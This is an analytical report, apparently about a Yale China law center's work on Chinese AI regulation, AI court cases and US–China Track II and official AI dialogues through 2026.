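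A different group published the draft by Zhang and Yang in March 2024. A commercial translation company translated it into English for CSET, and CSET's Ben Murphy edited the translation. The second version of the Model Law followed in April. It would require companies to get a license only for AI activities on a special list and to register the rest, which Akin Gump saw as a way to keep compliance costs down. The center produced none of these translations.

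Legislative plans reveal little about what a law would contain. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment instead traces rules back to debates among scholars, journalists, companies and officials. On this view, the scholars' drafts are worth studying even if the legislature never considers them, because officials may borrow from them. Sheehan also saw the narrow AI rules as groundwork for a general law. That may still prove correct, but the delays since 2023 suggest that NPC Observer was right to be cautious about when, or whether, the law would come.

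### Data and AI in practice

Samm Sacks has long argued that Chinese data policy does not follow a single plan. Some officials want to keep data inside the country for security reasons, while others want it to move across borders because trade and new technology depend on it. The rules on sending data abroad fit her argument. In 2022 the CAC began requiring security assessments for many transfers. After foreign companies complained about the cost and uncertainty, it exempted many routine transfers in March 2024.

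One objection to Sacks's argument is that the two sides are not equally strong. The government can tighten the rules again by calling more data "important", and companies have little recourse if it does. Horsley noted that a company that disagrees with an assessment can only ask the CAC to reconsider, and the CAC's second answer is final. Sacks's argument is therefore better at explaining why the rules change than at predicting what will happen to a particular company.

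Karman Lucero and Daum have recently turned to court cases. In May 2026 they each spoke in Beijing in a series comparing American and Chinese approaches to AI. Lucero appeared on May 18 with Han Wu, a partner at the Chinese law firm King & Wood. According to Yale Center Beijing's announcement, the two would take a real dispute from one country, explain how it was resolved there, and ask how the other country's legal system might have handled it. They planned to cover AI inputs, such as copyrighted works and personal data, and outputs, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

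At an event on May 26, Daum spoke with Wenjuan Zhang, a Beijing lawyer who works on children's rights, about who should pay when AI causes harm. The Yale Center Beijing announcement mentions addiction, psychosis and self-driving cars, as well as older harms that AI makes easier to commit, including fraud and impersonation.

Court cases can show effects that a rule's text does not, such as how rules that look like instructions from a regulator can help a private company win a lawsuit. In February 2024, for example, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose AI service had produced images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court used the generative AI and deep synthesis rules to decide how careful the company should have been. It faulted the company for lacking a complaint channel, warnings to users and clear labels, and awarded the rights holder 10,000 yuan (about $1,400).

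The two countries also differ on who owns an AI-generated image. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court gave copyright to a man who made a picture with an AI tool, because his choice of prompts and settings showed enough creative effort. The US Copyright Office says prompts alone are generally not enough.

Such comparisons have limits. Chinese courts are not generally bound by earlier decisions, so another court could decide a similar case differently. Courts also don't publish every judgment, and the ones they promote may be the ones officials want people to follow.

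## How does the center engage with US–China rivalry over AI?

Some of the center's scholars also meet privately with Chinese experts, in Track II talks or, when officials take part, Track 1.5 talks. The center has disclosed very little about its own talks, so outsiders mostly learn how such talks work from other organizations that hold them.

### What unofficial talks are for

A private expert can suggest an idea that both governments are free to ignore, while an official who suggests it in a negotiation may seem to be making an offer. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that this gives governments "total deniability". He adds that people in government don't have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, and rely on outsiders who do.

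Privacy also protects the participants, particularly the Chinese ones. Karman Lucero of the center writes in *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, an essay for the commentary site Project Syndicate, that Chinese experts argue constantly about how to govern AI (Lucero, 2024). But few have dared to contradict national policy in public, he says, since the government's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing writes that researchers should be able to join such discussions without fearing that later travel or exchanges will become harder (Xiao, 2026).

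Lucero thinks Track II suits AI because so much depends on how each country would carry out an agreement. A president won't approve every use of a drone, so a deal on autonomous weapons would require each side to understand how the other's military would apply it. Experts can work through those details before or after the leaders agree on a principle.

His example of success is fentanyl. Biden raised the drug with Xi in 2023 and the two reached an agreement, after which Track II talks and police cooperation began to produce results. This example is weaker support than it seems, because the leaders' agreement came first and the police work may explain most of the results.

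### What is known about the center's talks

Most of the evidence comes from Lucero's biographies. An early 2025 biography in *AI Governance*, an event page from the University of Pennsylvania's CSCC, credits him with leading "multiple Track II dialogues" on military and civilian AI among academics, people from companies and other experts from the United States, China and elsewhere. By May 2026, his Yale Center Beijing biography described "multiple ongoing" dialogues, some of them Track 1.5, with policymakers taking part. Officials may have joined in the meantime, or the two biographies may describe the same meetings differently.

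Neither biography gives a partner organization, a date, a result, or the name of anyone else who attended. Lucero has also advised government agencies and international organizations, but the Pennsylvania page doesn't name them.

Robert Williams has a longer record in this kind of work. Coursalytics' *Robert Williams*, a copy of his Brookings biography, lists Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues on cybersecurity, technology governance, the South China Sea, trade and investment. It doesn't name partners or dates either, and it is unclear how much of the technology work concerned AI.

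Susan Thornton's best-documented role in such diplomacy is outside Yale. The Global Solutions Initiative lists her as director of the Forum on Asia-Pacific Security at the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York nonprofit. There is no public sign that she has led AI talks for the center.

The center has at least one related research project. Leifan Wang, who teaches international law at Tianjin University, was due to work there on AI and biosafety in US–China relations. She had earlier worked with experts from Johns Hopkins University to help draft biosecurity guidelines for scientists.

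People from the center have taken part in U.S.-China dialogues that the center did not run. Renmin University of China (2023) reported on an April 2023 dialogue with Yale about AI, which was mainly for students. Jamie Horsley was one of the faculty commentators, but the Yale co-chair came from the university's Jackson School of Global Affairs. Samm Sacks is listed in the program of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *2025 U.S.-China People's Dialogue* (2026), which was about cultural exchange and whose other American participants included a musician.

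The National Committee also runs a Track II dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The meetings are off the record, but the two sides publish joint recommendations and lists of delegates. The *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2023) lists seven Americans and the National Committee's 2025 agreement lists eight, none of them current scholars at the center. Graham Webster of Stanford, who was responsible for the center's Track II talks in the 2010s, is on both lists.

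The best-known Track II dialogue on military AI is between Brookings and Tsinghua. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, said at a Brookings event (2025) that it began in October 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) names the dialogue's funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, and explains that the teams met quietly in neutral countries. Brookings also works with the Yale center but presents this dialogue as its own project with Tsinghua.

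Even shorter meetings can leave a public record. CISS's *2025 China-U.S. Track II Dialogue* (2025), a notice from Tsinghua's security studies center, gives the date, chairs and topics of an online meeting with the Carnegie Endowment. The need for privacy doesn't fully explain why the Paul Tsai China Center publishes so little. It could name a partner and a topic without revealing who said what, unless its Chinese partners have asked it not to.

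### The policy views behind the talks

Paul Gewirtz has written about "de-risking", a term European and American officials adopted in 2023 in place of "decoupling". It suggests limiting particular dangers while most trade continues, which is close to the approach he favors. But the term does not specify which dangers to limit. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also says the United States needs only "to de-risk", the same week the Commerce Department tightened China's access to AI chips.

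Gewirtz has also worked with Brookings scholars on the future of a "rules-based international order". The phrase causes the same kind of trouble as "rule of law" did in his 1997 negotiations. Many American officials use it to mean a system that includes rules and alliances the United States helped build, while Chinese officials prefer an order centered on the United Nations. China also wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance, which the American side did not endorse at the first official talks in 2024.

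In a 2020 paper on Huawei and TikTok, Williams argued for looking at specific risks rather than treating all Chinese technology companies as one threat. For example, a company that supplies telephone networks might be able to spy on traffic or shut the network down, while a video app can collect personal data and influence what people see. Requiring the app to store data in the United States might reduce the risk to personal data but do nothing about the app's influence on users.

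The 2025 National Committee agreement recommended sorting controlled goods into civilian and military ones. This approach is harder to apply to AI because the same chips can train a model for hospitals and a model for the military, and a buyer can change plans after the sale.

Thornton favors engagement most openly. In July 2019 she and four others wrote "China is not an enemy", an open letter in the Washington Post that about 100 scholars and former officials signed. It criticized China's growing repression and its failure to keep trade commitments, but argued that treating the country as an enemy would hurt American interests and weaken moderate voices in Beijing. The letter predates the current race to build advanced AI, so it shows her general outlook more than her view of any particular AI policy.

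### The case against talking

The simplest objection to the talks is that they produce little. The Brookings–Tsinghua group has met for seven years, and Ryan Hass, a participant, admits that some rounds seemed to make no progress. He describes the group's progress as "jagged", with occasional jumps.

A more serious objection is that American participants can criticize their own government's policy, and often do, while Chinese participants mostly can't. Some of the Chinese participants also work for bodies close to the state. The 2023 digital economy delegation, for example, included the president of a research institute under China's industry ministry. Critics can argue that Beijing therefore gets to lobby Washington through respected Americans and gives up little in return.

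The 2023 agreement lends this some support. It recommended that the two countries avoid "national-security-based export restrictions on AI chips", a major Chinese demand, two months after Washington had tightened those restrictions. But the agreement also includes points Beijing was unlikely to welcome. The American team called for an end to exit bans on foreign businesspeople and complained that China revealed little about its chip policy.

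Edelman replies that these talks depend on "mutual interest", since the governments don't trust each other. For instance, both countries want to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. Washington can also reject bad advice. It kept its chip controls after the 2023 recommendation, and in November 2026 Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license.

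That answers the worry about lobbying better than the worry about results, because governments can ignore good advice too. A more modest benefit is that participants learn what the other side means. The 2025 agreement notes that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", while Americans use "AI security" for narrower matters such as weapons, cyber operations and loss of control over AI. Two governments could sign a statement on AI *anquan* and expect different things from it. The center's scholars are well suited to catching such misunderstandings because they spend much of their time on similar problems in Chinese law.

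### The official talks

The first official US–China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, supported by the CAC and other agencies, and objected to American export controls. The meeting produced no joint statement or specific project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The newsletter had earlier dismissed the meeting as "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" (Geopolitechs).

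Lucero and Hass explain the failure differently. Lucero thought the Americans wanted to discuss particular risks, while for China the meeting was mainly about its relationship with the United States. Hass calls the effort "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, which left each side with its own idea of the agenda. Better preparation could fix much of the problem if Hass is right, but would help only a little if Lucero is.

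In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official AI talks then lapsed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. But Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor.

China's commerce ministry announced on September 24 that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue as part of the latest round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). In 2024, Lucero described China as resisting American efforts to separate AI risks from export controls and the rest of the relationship. Including AI in the trade talks seems closer to what China wanted.

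During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They planned another round for November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while China calls it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

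Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting.

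In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first referred to "any military decisions" but then to "major" actions and operations. A rule for major operations might not cover a single drone choosing a target. Lucero thinks private experts should work out this sort of detail.

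### Can the center claim any influence?

Nobody has shown that the center's talks affected any of these official steps. Lucero's 2024 essay supported keeping nuclear launches under human control and creating a crisis hotline like the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The Lima statement came three months later, and the AI incident channel followed two years after that.

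But others proposed both ideas too. In May 2024, before the essay appeared, American officials had publicly urged China to commit to human control over nuclear weapons. Xiao proposed emergency contact points for AI incidents three weeks before the September 2026 agreement. Other Chinese experts had called for official talks to resume, including Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whom the newsletter AI Safety in China quotes.

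Jake Sullivan, the former center fellow, was national security adviser when the National Security Council helped lead the Geneva talks. He may well have taken ideas from his time at Yale into government, but this is not evidence about the later dialogues that Lucero organized.

The National Committee can make a slightly better case for its own dialogue. In October 2025 its delegates recommended official talks on compatible methods for testing AI models, and a year later Bessent told a National Committee audience to expect an exchange on testing. The delegates may have influenced him, or both may have responded to the same advances in AI. The center has published no recommendations from its talks, so outsiders can't compare them with what officials later said.
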